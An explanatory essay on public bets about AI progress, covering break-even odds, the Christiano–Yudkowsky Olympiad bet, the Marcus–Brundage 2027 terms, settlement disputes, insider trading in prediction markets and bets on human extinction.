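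A less artificial case is insurance. Suppose a dollar is worth $m$ times as much to someone if the event happens as it is if it doesn't. The break-even probability becomes

$$\frac{S}{S+mW}.$$

An illustrator who will lose most of her work if AI improves quickly might value money twice as much if that happens. At even odds, she would break even betting on fast progress if its probability were 33%, instead of the usual 50%. She could therefore sensibly make the bet while thinking fast progress unlikely. The formula also covers opponents who may not pay. If the chance of collecting is only 80%, then $m=0.8$ and an even bet is worth taking only when the bettor's probability of being right is above 56%.

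Risk aversion and unequal wealth move the line as well. A common assumption is that people value money by its logarithm, which means that doubling their savings is equally welcome whether they start with a little or a lot. Someone with savings $w$ should then accept only if

$$p>\frac{\ln\frac{w}{w-S}}{\ln\frac{w+W}{w-S}}.$$

To accept an even bet of $5,000, a risk-averse person with $10,000 needs to be at least 63% sure of winning, while a millionaire needs to be only 50.1% sure. If the millionaire is willing to bet and the poorer person refuses, the difference may reflect their wealth rather than their beliefs. But risk aversion is a poor reason to refuse small bets. If the stake is $100, the person with $10,000 needs to be only 50.3% sure.

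Small bets have the opposite problem, because people enjoy them. Smith said he made the first bet largely to publicise the fact that inflation was low and to have an excuse to go out for pizza, and the second so that he could write about it. If a bet brings publicity or fun worth $B$ to the bettor, the break-even probability falls to

$$\frac{S-B}{S+W}.$$

Someone who bets $100 at even odds needs a 50% chance of winning to break even on average. If the bet also brings them publicity worth $40, win or lose, they need only a 30% chance, and if the publicity is worth $100, they break even with no chance of winning. A blogger with a large audience might easily get $100 worth of publicity from a bet. For a bet to show what both sides believe, the stake therefore has to be large enough to outweigh the publicity but small enough for both to lose comfortably. If their incomes are very different,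 there may be no such sum.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and the best-known advocate of betting, thinks Smith's examples are too clever to matter. In Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, he argues that ordinary people keep their bets separate from the rest of their finances, so when they bet on inflation, they think about inflation and not their other investments. Tabarrok adds that most personal bets would be difficult to hedge, since there is no market in, say, how a particular expert will answer a question. Caplan and Tabarrok are probably right about most bettors. People who bet on AI may be an exception, because many work in the field, and their salaries, shares and reputations already depend on how fast it moves.

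### What does a refusal show?

In Bet On It's *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option*, Caplan argues that a single bet proves little but counts in the winner's favour, and that a long run of wins is a strong sign of good judgement. His boldest claim is that people who refuse to bet at all know, deep down, that they don't know what they're talking about.

People have too many other reasons to refuse a bet for a refusal to show that they doubt their own views. Scott Sumner, an economist who has chosen not to bet, gave some of these reasons at Econlib in December 2024. Winning $50 wouldn't change his life, he would feel bad for a friend who lost, and strangers might not pay. If he accepted one challenge, hostile readers would demand many more. For large sums, he would want to ask his wife. Tyler Cowen made a similar point in Marginal Revolution's *Must you bet your views?* (2009). He gave opinions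 on hundreds of topics and hundreds of readers might want to bet, so he thought it reasonable to refuse them all as a matter of policy.

A challenge to bet can also fail to test what the two sides disagree about. In 2009 Greg Mankiw invited Paul Krugman to bet on whether the US economy would reach the Obama administration's growth forecast for 2013. Many people read Krugman's silence as cowardice. One of Cowen's readers pointed out that Krugman thought the stimulus was too small, so he could reject Mankiw's economics and still expect growth to fall short of the forecast.

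People may also refuse a bet because they suspect that whoever offers it knows something they don't. Suppose we think an event is 60% likely, and a stranger offers us even money against it. If such offers are twice as common when the event isn't going to happen, our odds should fall from 3:2 to 3:4, a probability of 43%, and we should decline, even though we were sincere about the 60%. According to the account of betting on LessWrong, a forum where bets are popular, people should generally either accept a bet or change their beliefs until it no longer looks profitable. That's good advice, but an onlooker sees only the refusal and can't tell whether we changed our minds or were bluffing.

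Still, a refusal carries some information. Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, grants most of Smith's and Cowen's points but argues that the expected winnings should often outweigh the drawbacks. Suppose that 30% of sincere people would accept a certain bet and only 5% of bluffers would. An acceptance then favours sincerity by six to one, while a refusal favours bluffing by 95 to 70, or about 1.4 to one. These percentages are invented, but acceptances will be much more informative than refusals as long as most sincere people decline bets. If somebody turns down every bet as a matter of policy, we learn nothing about any particular claim from their refusal.

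### Does betting make arguments worse?

Cowen also thinks that bets harm bettors. After losing one to Caplan about US unemployment, he complained that betting locks people into positions, gets them rooting for one outcome, turns the result into a status contest and leaves the winner in a mood to celebrate. Caplan answered each point in Econlib's *Tyler on the meta-lesson of our unemployment bet* (2016). He said that bets lock people in only by making them state their positions clearly, and that rooting for an outcome is harmless unless the bettor can influence it. On celebration, he thought it much worse that pundits who never bet can celebrate all the time, because they never say in advance what would count as winning.

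Caplan is persuasive about vague pundits but too quick about lock-in. People already find it hard to abandon a view that they've stated in public, and a bet gives them another reason to hold on. Ajeya Cotra raised her forecast of METR's time horizon from 24 hours to over 100 within weeks. If she had bet a large sum on a figure below 50, she would have had to announce that she expected to lose it. A bettor can in principle buy back a bet or place an opposite one with somebody else, but that is difficult when the terms are unique to two people. (Caplan's defence of rooting is also weaker in AI, where some bettors can influence the result.)

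Cowen had earlier worried that a duty to bet would be a tax on ideas. Caplan conceded in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that it would also tax thinking out loud, at least for people who won't back down when others criticise them constructively. An idea with a 10% chance of being right can be very valuable, but challenges to bet at even odds would discourage people from voicing it. Fair odds are the obvious remedy, since someone who gives the idea a 10% chance can bet on it at 20 to one, which implies a probability under 5%, and profit on average. But they should still expect to lose nine such bets in ten, and if onlookers count only wins and losses, a run of excellent bets can look like bad judgement. Someone who bets only on near-certainties can likewise appear to have good judgement even if the bets are poor. Sumner noticed that many of Caplan's own bets were lopsided.

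### Christiano and Yudkowsky's Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided several of these problems by not betting money. In November 2021 they were looking for a question on which their views of AI progress led to different predictions, and they chose the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI system built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano calls the stake "epistemic credit", which they measured in *bits*. One bit means that one person gave twice as high a probability to what happened as the other did.

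If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08}=1\text{ bit},$$

and if it didn't, Christiano would gain

$$\log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84}\approx0.13\text{ bits}.$$

This is the difference between their base-2 log scores. On a strict reading, an observer who had trusted them equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a yes, and Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky after a no. In betting terms, Yudkowsky staked 0.13 to win 1, which implies a probability of $0.13/1.13$, or about 12%. That lies between their two forecasts, so each could expect to gain by his own forecast.

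This bet is more informative than a cash bet because it records both probabilities, not just odds that fall between them. Yudkowsky's "at least" left his exact probability unclear, so Christiano urged him to name a higher figure if he had one. At 30%, Yudkowsky would have gained 1.9 bits from a yes and lost 0.4 from a no. Christiano eventually treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had each solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that the bet had resolved yes. Yudkowsky won his bit because he had given gold a higher probability than Christiano had, but he too had thought it unlikely, and both forecasts were too low. Early trading in a play-money market on the same question moved between 58% and 40%. That market was thin and behaved oddly at first, but even a forecast of 40%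 would have scored 1.3 bits more than Yudkowsky's.

Christiano had also given less than 4% to AI solving the hardest problem, which under his rule was usually the sixth. Neither company's model solved the sixth problem in 2025, and the perfect scores came a year later. Yudkowsky had never given a number for this, so Christiano got no credit for it. Winning gold without solving the sixth problem fits a worry Christiano had raised in 2022, that a medal could depend on luck because a system with four attempts would probably meet at least one easy set of problems. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), this is more or less what happened. An Olympiad normally has two hard problems, but this one had only one, which was exceptionally hard. The American team's coach, Evan Chen, rated its difficulty at 50 and the other five problems between 5 and 25. AI had already solved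 a problem rated 30 in another contest that spring, and one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad.

Epoch AI's title is right about what an informed person could learn from the result in July 2025, when AI was already close to gold. The result could still have been informative to someone who held Christiano's 2022 views. But most of the evidence had arrived before the medal, and he should have been changing his mind along the way.

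Christiano had written down in advance how he expected to do that. A gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to around 40%. It would also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. These figures imply what he should have concluded from a no:

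$$\frac{0.25-0.08\times0.40}{0.92}\approx0.237.$$

Four years without a gold medal would have lowered his 25% by only about one percentage point.

Christiano was much more cautious about what the bet showed about the two people. He had first written that the weight given to the winner should change by the factors above, but moved this to a footnote after a reader objected that a factor of 1.05 for a yes would be more reasonable. Each of them had thought about the question for a few hours at most. Christiano called his forecast mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in, with little bearing on their deeper disagreement about whether AI progress will be gradual. In his reply, Yudkowsky gave no figures for how much anyone should change their mind. He stressed that they reached the Olympiad question only after he had named several other developments that seemed likelier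 on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before AI ends the world. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but noted that it would be hard for Yudkowsky to win such a bet before 2045 unless the world ended.

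## How are the terms of an AI bet written, and how do they fail?

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on a single contest with its own problems, dates and medals. A bet about AI in general needs many more terms. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, written in December 2024, sets out unusually detailed terms for a bet between two people with opposite views of AI. Gary Marcus is a scientist and author known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier. If AI systems can do eight of the ten tasks below by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If they can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

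| Task | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1. Watch a new film, follow the plot and know when to laugh | Invents nothing, and can summarise without spoilers |
| 2. Read new novels and answer questions about them | Reliable, and goes beyond the literal text |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries | Engaging, with no obvious inventions |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game and solve its puzzles | Within minutes or hours |
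| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs | No invented cases |
| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of code from a plain description | Reliably free of bugs |
| 7. Write books, both fiction and non-fiction | Worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |
| 8. Write screenplays | Worthy of an Oscar |
| 9. Make scientific discoveries | Paradigm-shifting and worthy of a Nobel Prize |
| 10. Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check | Works on arbitrary proofs (later softened) |

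### The small print

The threshold of eight is harder to reach than it looks, because tasks 7, 8 and 9 all call for prize-winning work and Brundage can miss only two tasks. He needs AI to do at least one of these three even if it manages everything else. A reader commented that the three tasks verged on superintelligence and that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

A task counts if AI could technically have done it by the deadline at modest cost, even if no AI has done it publicly. The terms define modest cost as about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. This protects Brundage if nobody builds a system for a task with no commercial value, but the judges may then have to decide whether AI could have done something it never did. The cost limit is also ambiguous, because $1 million is modest for a system that writes obituaries but far too much for a single obituary.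 AI must do tasks 7 to 9 "with little or no human involvement", so people can presumably spend the ten person-weeks setting up the system but not improving the screenplay it writes.

Marcus and Brundage wanted to test for *general* intelligence, so ten completely separate systems would not count, though some tailoring to each task is fine. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which Marcus had included in earlier proposals. Such tasks would have made the bet depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Leaving them out was sensible, because a bet is more informative when both sides have thought about the subject.

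A panel of judges that both men accept will decide the result. The judges can consult anyone and take months over it. The published terms don't name the judges or specify what happens if the two men can't agree on a panel.

The terms have already needed amendments. One requires the biographies and obituaries to match those in the New York Times in length and quality. A larger one changed task 10 after a discussion between the mathematician Daniel Litt and Ernest Davis, who had framed the task. Software can check a proof only if the results that the proof relies on are also in a form it can check, so checking one short paper might require translating a large amount of earlier work into that form. The revised task covers only proofs that rely on existing libraries of formal mathematics, or that a person could trace back to such libraries by reading at most $N$ extra pages. The value of $N$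 was still to be announced.

The amendment also set a test of 20 papers from different areas and required success on all 20, so the "softened" task still demanded high reliability. A system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would pass only $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of the time. At 99%, it would pass 82% of the time.

### What the odds say about the two men

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he breaks even at a probability of

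$$\frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000+2{,}000}\approx91\%.$$

A 91% chance of winning is very high for a bet that requires prize-winning work. Even if tasks 7 to 9 were independent and the other seven were certain to be completed, each of the three would need a 55% chance of completion for Brundage to have a 91% chance of winning.

To accept these odds, Marcus only has to believe that the probability is below 91%, as do almost all people who doubt that AGI is close and many who don't. In an update to the terms, the two men correctly told readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which they said reflected Brundage's confidence.

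The odds may also exaggerate Brundage's confidence, because at the end of the terms each man promised to donate his own sum whoever wins. Brundage gives away $20,000 even if he wins, so the bet only decides who chooses the charity.

Suppose Brundage would have given the $20,000 to charity anyway, and thinks a dollar does 90% as much good at Marcus's charity as at his own. Losing then costs him the equivalent of $2,000, and winning gains him the equivalent of $200. The break-even probability is still 91%, but the stakes are ten times smaller, so publicity matters more. If he gave himself only a 17% chance, his expected loss would be

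$$0.83\times\$2{,}000-0.17\times\$200=\$1{,}626.$$

Publicity for his views might well be worth that much to Brundage, so the $20,000 is weaker evidence of his confidence than it seems. If the two men happened to like the same charity, no money would be at stake. None of this shows that Brundage is bluffing, and the terms describe the bet as a test of views he had already stated.

### How many tasks can AI do now?

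In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning and Marcus 83%. Only 54 people had made forecasts, and AI has changed so much since then that these shouldn't be treated as today's odds. The forecasters were more optimistic about some of the individual tasks. They gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about novels before 2030, and a 90% chance that it could convert arbitrary proofs by then. These questions allow two more years than the bet, but the forecasts suggest that the obstacle was completing all eight tasks needed to win.

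Marcus (2025) forecast in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks that year. At the end of the year, he marked this as correct in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* and added that perhaps no system had solved any. He is one of the bettors, and he didn't list the tasks he had in mind. His forecast was also about a single system, while the bet allows some variation between tasks.

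Evidence from 2026 is more favourable to Brundage. Task 10 looks close, because AI systems had produced software-checked proofs by August. But it isn't clearly met, because it requires them to translate 20 proofs written by other people without a failure, which is different from producing their own.

Whether AI passes Task 6 depends on how strictly the judges read "reliably". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on some easy-to-check software engineering (SWE) jobs that would take a person years. At 90% reliability, it predicts success only on jobs that would take a person hours or days. Writing ten thousand lines of code is therefore within reach at 50% reliability, but doubtful at 90% if no bugs are allowed.

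AI systems have finished Pokémon games (task 4), but those games are old and have many online guides. Tasks 1, 2, 3 and 5 seem plausible for current systems, though one invented legal case could fail a brief. The creative tasks are further off, since by August Cotra had found neither a festival-quality film nor an excellent text adventure made by AI. A paradigm-shifting discovery is hard to recognise quickly even when a person makes it, and Nobel committees often wait decades before awarding a prize. Brundage could therefore come close on seven tasks and still lose.

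### When the wording misses the intent

The Olympiad gold of July 2025 shows how much a bet's wording can matter, because people had bet on the same achievement under different rules.

| Where people bet | What a "yes" required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between Christiano and Yudkowsky | An AI built before the contest wins gold | Yes |
| Manifold | Either man acknowledges that AI has done it | Resolved on 9 December, with a "yes" due under the rule |
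| Polymarket | One of two prize organisations shows that an AI has won | Apparently no |

Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade with real money, opened one contract with a promise to pay "yes" if any AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025. The next sentence listed the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad prize as the sources that would settle it. According to Struct, a site that displays such trades, 929 people traded about $1 million on the question. The last trades came months after Google and OpenAI had announced their gold-medal scores, but "yes" cost 0.1 cents and "no" cost 99.9, so traders were almost certain that the contract would pay "no".

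Yudkowsky foresaw this kind of problem in 2021, when he noticed that the Grand Challenge required the AI to be open source before the first day of the contest. As quoted in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a prediction count as false even though the technology existed. The experimental systems that Google and OpenAI used didn't meet the condition. A "no" would therefore be correct under the contract's wording, but a reader who took the final price as a forecast of AI's mathematical ability would have been badly misled. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, traders have a rude word, "rulescuck", for someone who foresees an event but loses on a technicality.

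Manifold avoided the technicality by leaving the verdict to Christiano and Yudkowsky, but its traders argued about what the two had meant. Yudkowsky had written about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had written about an AI built before the contest. One trader thought that a new model should count if it earned gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them. Another replied that such a model would not have been built before that contest, and bet 10,000 units of play money on "no".

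Christiano eventually posted a long clarification. The AI would have four and a half hours for each day's problems, as human competitors do, and could submit only one proof per problem. A company could not enter a hundred different systems and report the best. Without that last rule, if each system had an independent 2% chance of gold, the chance of at least one gold would be $1-0.98^{100}$, or 87%.

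He repeatedly said he doubted these cases would come up. He also said he would have given 10% instead of 8% if an AI could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year, and that he and Yudkowsky might not have been predicting quite the same event. This didn't matter in the end, because systems that were ready in time won gold at the right contest. The bet would have been much harder to settle if the medal-winning attempt had come in November.

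### When people disagree about the result

Some terms seem clear until someone has to apply them. In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet that image generators would be able to draw complicated scenes correctly within three years. He and his opponent agreed on five descriptions, and Alexander would win if an AI got every detail right for at least three of them, with ten attempts at each.

Three months later, Alexander announced on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that he had won. He had used Google's Imagen, which would not draw people, so the descriptions had robots instead. Readers objected that some details were still wrong. Alexander withdrew the claim, then announced a win again in 2025, after a newer system from OpenAI had drawn the scenes properly.

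He turned out to be right about the technology, but the first announcement was a mistake because he had changed the test and was judging images that he wanted to pass. He also had little to gain by hurrying, since someone who bets that something will happen *by* a date can wait for a clearer case as long as some time remains.

Marcus and Brundage will have independent judges, which removes the second problem. But judging whether a screenplay is "Oscar-caliber" depends far more on taste than judging where a key is in a picture. If each of three judges independently has an 80% chance of ruling correctly on a borderline screenplay, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. A shared prejudice against machine writing would undermine that independence, so it would help to hide which screenplays came from an AI.

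Another remedy is to allow results between a win and a loss. Christiano said that if he couldn't tell how contest judges would have graded an AI's proofs, he would settle the question at his own probability that they deserved gold. In the Marcus–Brundage bet, a panel that thought it 60% likely that AI had met the terms could let Brundage direct 60% of the combined $22,000, and Marcus the rest. A small disagreement about one screenplay would then move a little of the money instead of all of it. The disadvantage is that there would be no clear winner, which many people want from a public bet.

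### When one side knows or controls the outcome

Employees of an AI company may know the date of its next release, and some of them can change it. Some trades in markets on such events already appear to have been made by employees. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a 2026 WIRED report that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or the trades.

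The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 Polymarket positions on OpenAI events since March 2023 as suspected insider trades. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 accounts with no history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. This is suspicious, but the evidence would be stronger with a count of the new accounts that bet large amounts on the wrong outcome.

In May 2026, US prosecutors brought criminal charges in a similar case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025 and made about $1.2 million using his employer's private data. The bets concerned which people would top Google's search rankings, not AI progress. Fortune (2026) reports that he allegedly first backed the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then placed new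 bets when the internal data showed the singer D4vd ahead. Prosecutors still have to prove these allegations. Staff at an AI company could do much the same with unpublished benchmark scores.

On 25 February 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US prediction markets, warned traders about two situations that can break the law or an exchange's rules, according to Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026). These are trading with some influence over the outcome and trading on confidential information in breach of a duty, such as one owed to an employer. Greenberg Traurig's *Prediction Markets* reports that the CFTC's enforcement director has said trading on information learned at work will probably fall into the second category. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* notes that events controlled by one or a few people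 are especially easy to manipulate. The release date of an AI model is one example.

The law on insider trading in prediction markets is still unsettled. JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* notes that the CFTC relies on Rule 180.1, which bans deception and manipulation but doesn't expressly ban insider trading. Traders in commodity markets have always used private information. A farmer who sells grain ahead of the harvest, for example, knows more about the crop than the buyer does. Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that cases have depended on whether someone misused information in breach of a duty to its source. It is less clear how that would apply to a company that bets on its own plans, because the information is its own. In *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet* (2026), the lawyer Tamara de Silva argues that the rule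 is not yet adequate. By July the CFTC had proposed a new rule to draw clearer boundaries.

Exchanges also punish traders themselves. Kalshi, another prediction market, suspended a video editor for two years and took $20,397.58 from him, made up of his profits of $5,397.58 and a penalty of $15,000. Ignoring the suspension, a fine of this size makes cheating unprofitable on average only if the chance of getting caught is above

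$$\frac{5{,}397.58}{20{,}397.58}\approx26\%.$$

On an exchange where traders can open new accounts under false names, the chance may well be lower.

Insider trading usually makes a market's price more accurate, because the insider's knowledge moves it in the right direction. But a price that jumps to 95% the night before a release reflects a leak rather than skill at forecasting AI. A trader's track record doesn't show skill either if the profits came from an employer's secrets. Broad terms offer some protection against insider trading. Nobody at OpenAI could know in 2024 whether AI would manage eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks, but someone there might well have known the release date of the next model.

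### When the loser may not pay

Prediction markets solve this problem by collecting the money first. On Polymarket, the buyer of "yes" at 0.1 cents and the buyer of "no" at 99.9 cents together put in the full dollar that the winner will receive. Private bettors can do the same through *escrow*, in which a third party holds both stakes until the bet settles.

Escrow can be expensive when a bet lasts for years. If Brundage had locked up $20,000 for three years and could otherwise have earned 4% a year on it, he would have given up

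$$20{,}000\times(1.04^3-1)\approx\$2{,}500$$

in interest. That is more than the $2,000 he could win, so the bet would have lost money even if he was certain of the result. The stakes would have to earn interest in escrow for such a bet to make financial sense. Manifold had a similar problem with play money, and lent some of it back to traders. One of them remarked that, with loans, he would lose little if the Olympiad market took a long time to settle.

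Most public bettors rely on reputation to make the loser pay. This works reasonably well for people who write under their own names and want readers to trust them later, but badly for strangers or when the debt is large compared with the value of the loser's reputation. Courts may not help, because private wagers are unenforceable in many American states, although British law has allowed winners to sue since 2007. Marcus and Brundage's pledge makes defaulting less tempting, because the loser has promised to give the money away in any case and saves nothing by disputing the result.

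### Better terms

The easiest precaution is to test the terms on imaginary results before anyone agrees to them. In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky could have asked how they would settle the bet if a company announced a gold medal in November, using a secret system and its own graders. Neither would have known then which answer would help him. By the time Christiano wrote his clarification, traders had staked play money on both sides, and each clause reduced the value of somebody's position.

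Bettors should also write a sentence about what they are trying to find out, and let the judge use it when the detailed terms give a silly answer. If the contract names an outside source, they need to read that source's rules and add a substitute in case it shuts down or never gives a verdict. The judges should agree to serve before the bet starts, with a replacement for anyone who drops out. For a question of taste, the bettors can collect a few examples that would barely pass and a few that would barely fail.

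Each side should disclose jobs, shares and confidential knowledge that bear on the result. If either side can influence the outcome, finding another question is usually better than writing a clause against cheating. A small bet between people with reputations to lose needs little more than a public promise to pay. A larger one needs an escrow account that pays interest and a deadline for the judges to rule.

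## How can people bet on human extinction?

Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect their winnings afterwards, as they could with a bet on a mathematics contest, because nobody would be left to pay them or to spend the money. If they lose, they still have to pay, so at ordinary odds the best they can do is break even. Even a person who is 99% sure of extinction should therefore refuse to bet.

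People can bet on human extinction if the optimist pays first. The pessimist can spend the money before the predicted extinction, and pays back a larger sum if humanity still exists on an agreed date.

### Caplan and Yudkowsky

In January 2017, Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned" AI (roughly, AI that no human controls) ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan (2017) published the full terms. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth, so he would win even if an AI had started a nuclear war that killed most people. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's main heir if the heir inherits more than $200 from him.

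Caplan would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause. This would have cost him nothing, since he can't collect if humanity is extinct, whatever the cause.

Neither man considered the bet a good measure of his estimate of the risk. Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would stay below 5.5%, because at 5.5% his $100 would double by 2030 anyway. Yudkowsky explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, so he wanted Caplan to bet on human survival. He stressed that the bet didn't necessarily represent a "strong epistemic stance".

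### The break-even probability

Suppose the pessimist receives $1 now and repays $k$ dollars after $T$ years if the world survives. He puts the probability of extinction by then at $p$, so he expects to repay $(1-p)k$ on average. If he values a dollar today as much as $(1+r)^T$ dollars at the deadline, assuming he lives to see it, the bet is worth taking when

$$(1+r)^T>(1-p)k,$$

which we can rearrange as

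$$p>1-\frac{(1+r)^T}{k}.$$

For the 2017 bet, $k=2$ and $T$ is about 13. At a real interest rate of 5%, Yudkowsky breaks even if he gives extinction a probability of

$$1-\frac{1.05^{13}}{2}\approx6\%.$$

(Caplan later described the term as 12 years, which would make it 10%.)

Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, has twice accepted much worse terms. Grilo (2024), *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the earlier bet. Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Caplan (2026), *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, describes the later bet, in which Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030.

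Both of Colbourn's bets double the money in about 3.7 years, so their break-even probabilities are almost identical.

| Bet | Yearly real return if the world survives | Break-even at $r=2\%$ | At $r=5\%$ | At $r=10\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 13 years | 5.5% | 35% | 6% | 0% |
| Colbourn's two bets, 3.7 years | 21% | 46% | 40% | 29% |

The table supports Caplan's description of the 2017 bet, since raising the interest rate from 2% to 10% lowers the break-even probability from 35% to zero. The 2026 bet depends much more on extinction. Caplan thinks it is a far better deal for him, but adds that people who fear AI should think the opposite, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected. For them to be right, the risk must have grown enormously, because at 5% interest the break-even risk of extinction is about 0.5% a year for the 2017 bet and 13% a year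 for the 2026 bet.

### What the bets reveal

Colbourn told Grilo that AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. He thought there was about a 50% chance he would never have to repay, which is above the 40% threshold. Grilo put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million per year. By their own estimates, both could expect to gain.

But Colbourn also gave reasons for betting that would apply at a much lower probability. He expected his investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double if the world survived. In that case $(1+r)^T$ is at least 2, and the break-even probability is zero. He also thought that money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more than twice as much good as the same amount in 2028. And he wanted publicity, to show how seriously he took the danger.

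The formula also assumes that the pessimist spends the money before the deadline. If Colbourn saved Caplan's $250 at 5%, he would have about $300 in 2030 and owe $500. If the world had ended by then, the $300 would be useless. A commenter on Grilo's post argued that betting on doom can only benefit people who plan to spend all their money before the debt comes due, or who are really betting on high investment returns.

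The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's 2017 post how the bet differed from any other loan. A mortgage also goes unrepaid if the world ends. This makes it hard to infer people's beliefs from these bets. A person who could borrow $250 at 5% would owe $300 in 2030 instead of $500, so the loan is better whatever probability they give to extinction. The 40% threshold is for choosing between Colbourn's bets and doing nothing, not between the bets and borrowing. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could get loans backed by cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise and he risked losing the collateral.

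We could learn more by asking a pessimist for the largest repayment they would accept, which is

$$k_{\max}=\frac{(1+r)^T}{1-p}.$$

Over 3.7 years at 5% interest, someone who gives extinction a 10% chance should agree to repay up to 1.3 times the money they receive, someone at 50% up to 2.4 times, and someone at 90% up to 12 times. A large multiple also makes the interest rate less important. One of Caplan's readers reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a nonaligned superintelligence and the world is *not* destroyed. Assuming 5% interest and repayment in 2030, the bet was worth taking for Yudkowsky if he gave this outcome less than about a 3% chance. His acceptance is better evidence of his views than the $100 from Caplan, though he could also have accepted because he doubted that superintelligence would come at all.

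### Will the pessimist repay?

The optimist has to worry about default as well as extinction. At 5% interest, Caplan needed at least a 94% chance of getting his $200 in 2030 to break even on the 2017 bet. A 6% chance that Yudkowsky forgets, can't pay or refuses would eliminate Caplan's expected profit even if extinction were impossible. Grilo calculated that he needed to receive only 60% of the promised sum on average, and expected about 90%. Since he considered extinction almost impossible, his doubts must have been about whether Colbourn would pay.

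Default also makes the bet more attractive to the pessimist. If he thinks there is a chance $d$ that he won't pay even if the world survives, his break-even probability falls to

$$1-\frac{(1+r)^T}{k(1-d)}.$$

With $d=20\%$, the threshold for Colbourn's bets falls from 40% to about 25%. One commenter went further, arguing that someone who really expects the world to end within four years has little reason to set money aside for the debt and is therefore risky to bet with. Colbourn objected that this attitude, using up what everyone shares for a short-term gain, had created the danger from AI in the first place. He was relying on his public reputation, which he said he valued more than the stakes.

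Escrow, the usual protection against default, doesn't work for bets on extinction. To receive $250, Colbourn would have to lock up $500 that he could otherwise spend before extinction. Someone had also told him that a contract secured on his house probably couldn't be enforced. In March 2025 a forum member posted a legal template for a "conditional gift deed" as an alternative to wagers on AI doom.

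Colbourn was willing to bet up to $250,000, and several people offered to bet against him, some for six-figure sums. Far fewer offered to join him on the pessimistic side. He would have preferred an opponent who dismissed the danger completely, since most of the people making offers already took it fairly seriously.

A pessimist who wants an ordinary bet could bet on an event that makes survival more likely, such as a moratorium on new data centres. If it passes, they win money they will probably have time to spend, and if it fails, they lose money they may not have lived to use. Neither side has to lend the other money, but others can only learn from the bet how likely the pessimist thinks the moratorium is, not how they judge the risk of extinction.

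### Should people who expect doom borrow heavily?

Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. He argues that they obviously would if they took their own view seriously.

In an extreme case, borrowing is a sound way to bet on human extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, three economists writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagine someone who gives humanity a 50% chance of going extinct next year and otherwise expects the same income as now. This person expects to repay only $5 on a $10 loan at zero interest, and should want to borrow at any real interest rate below 100%.

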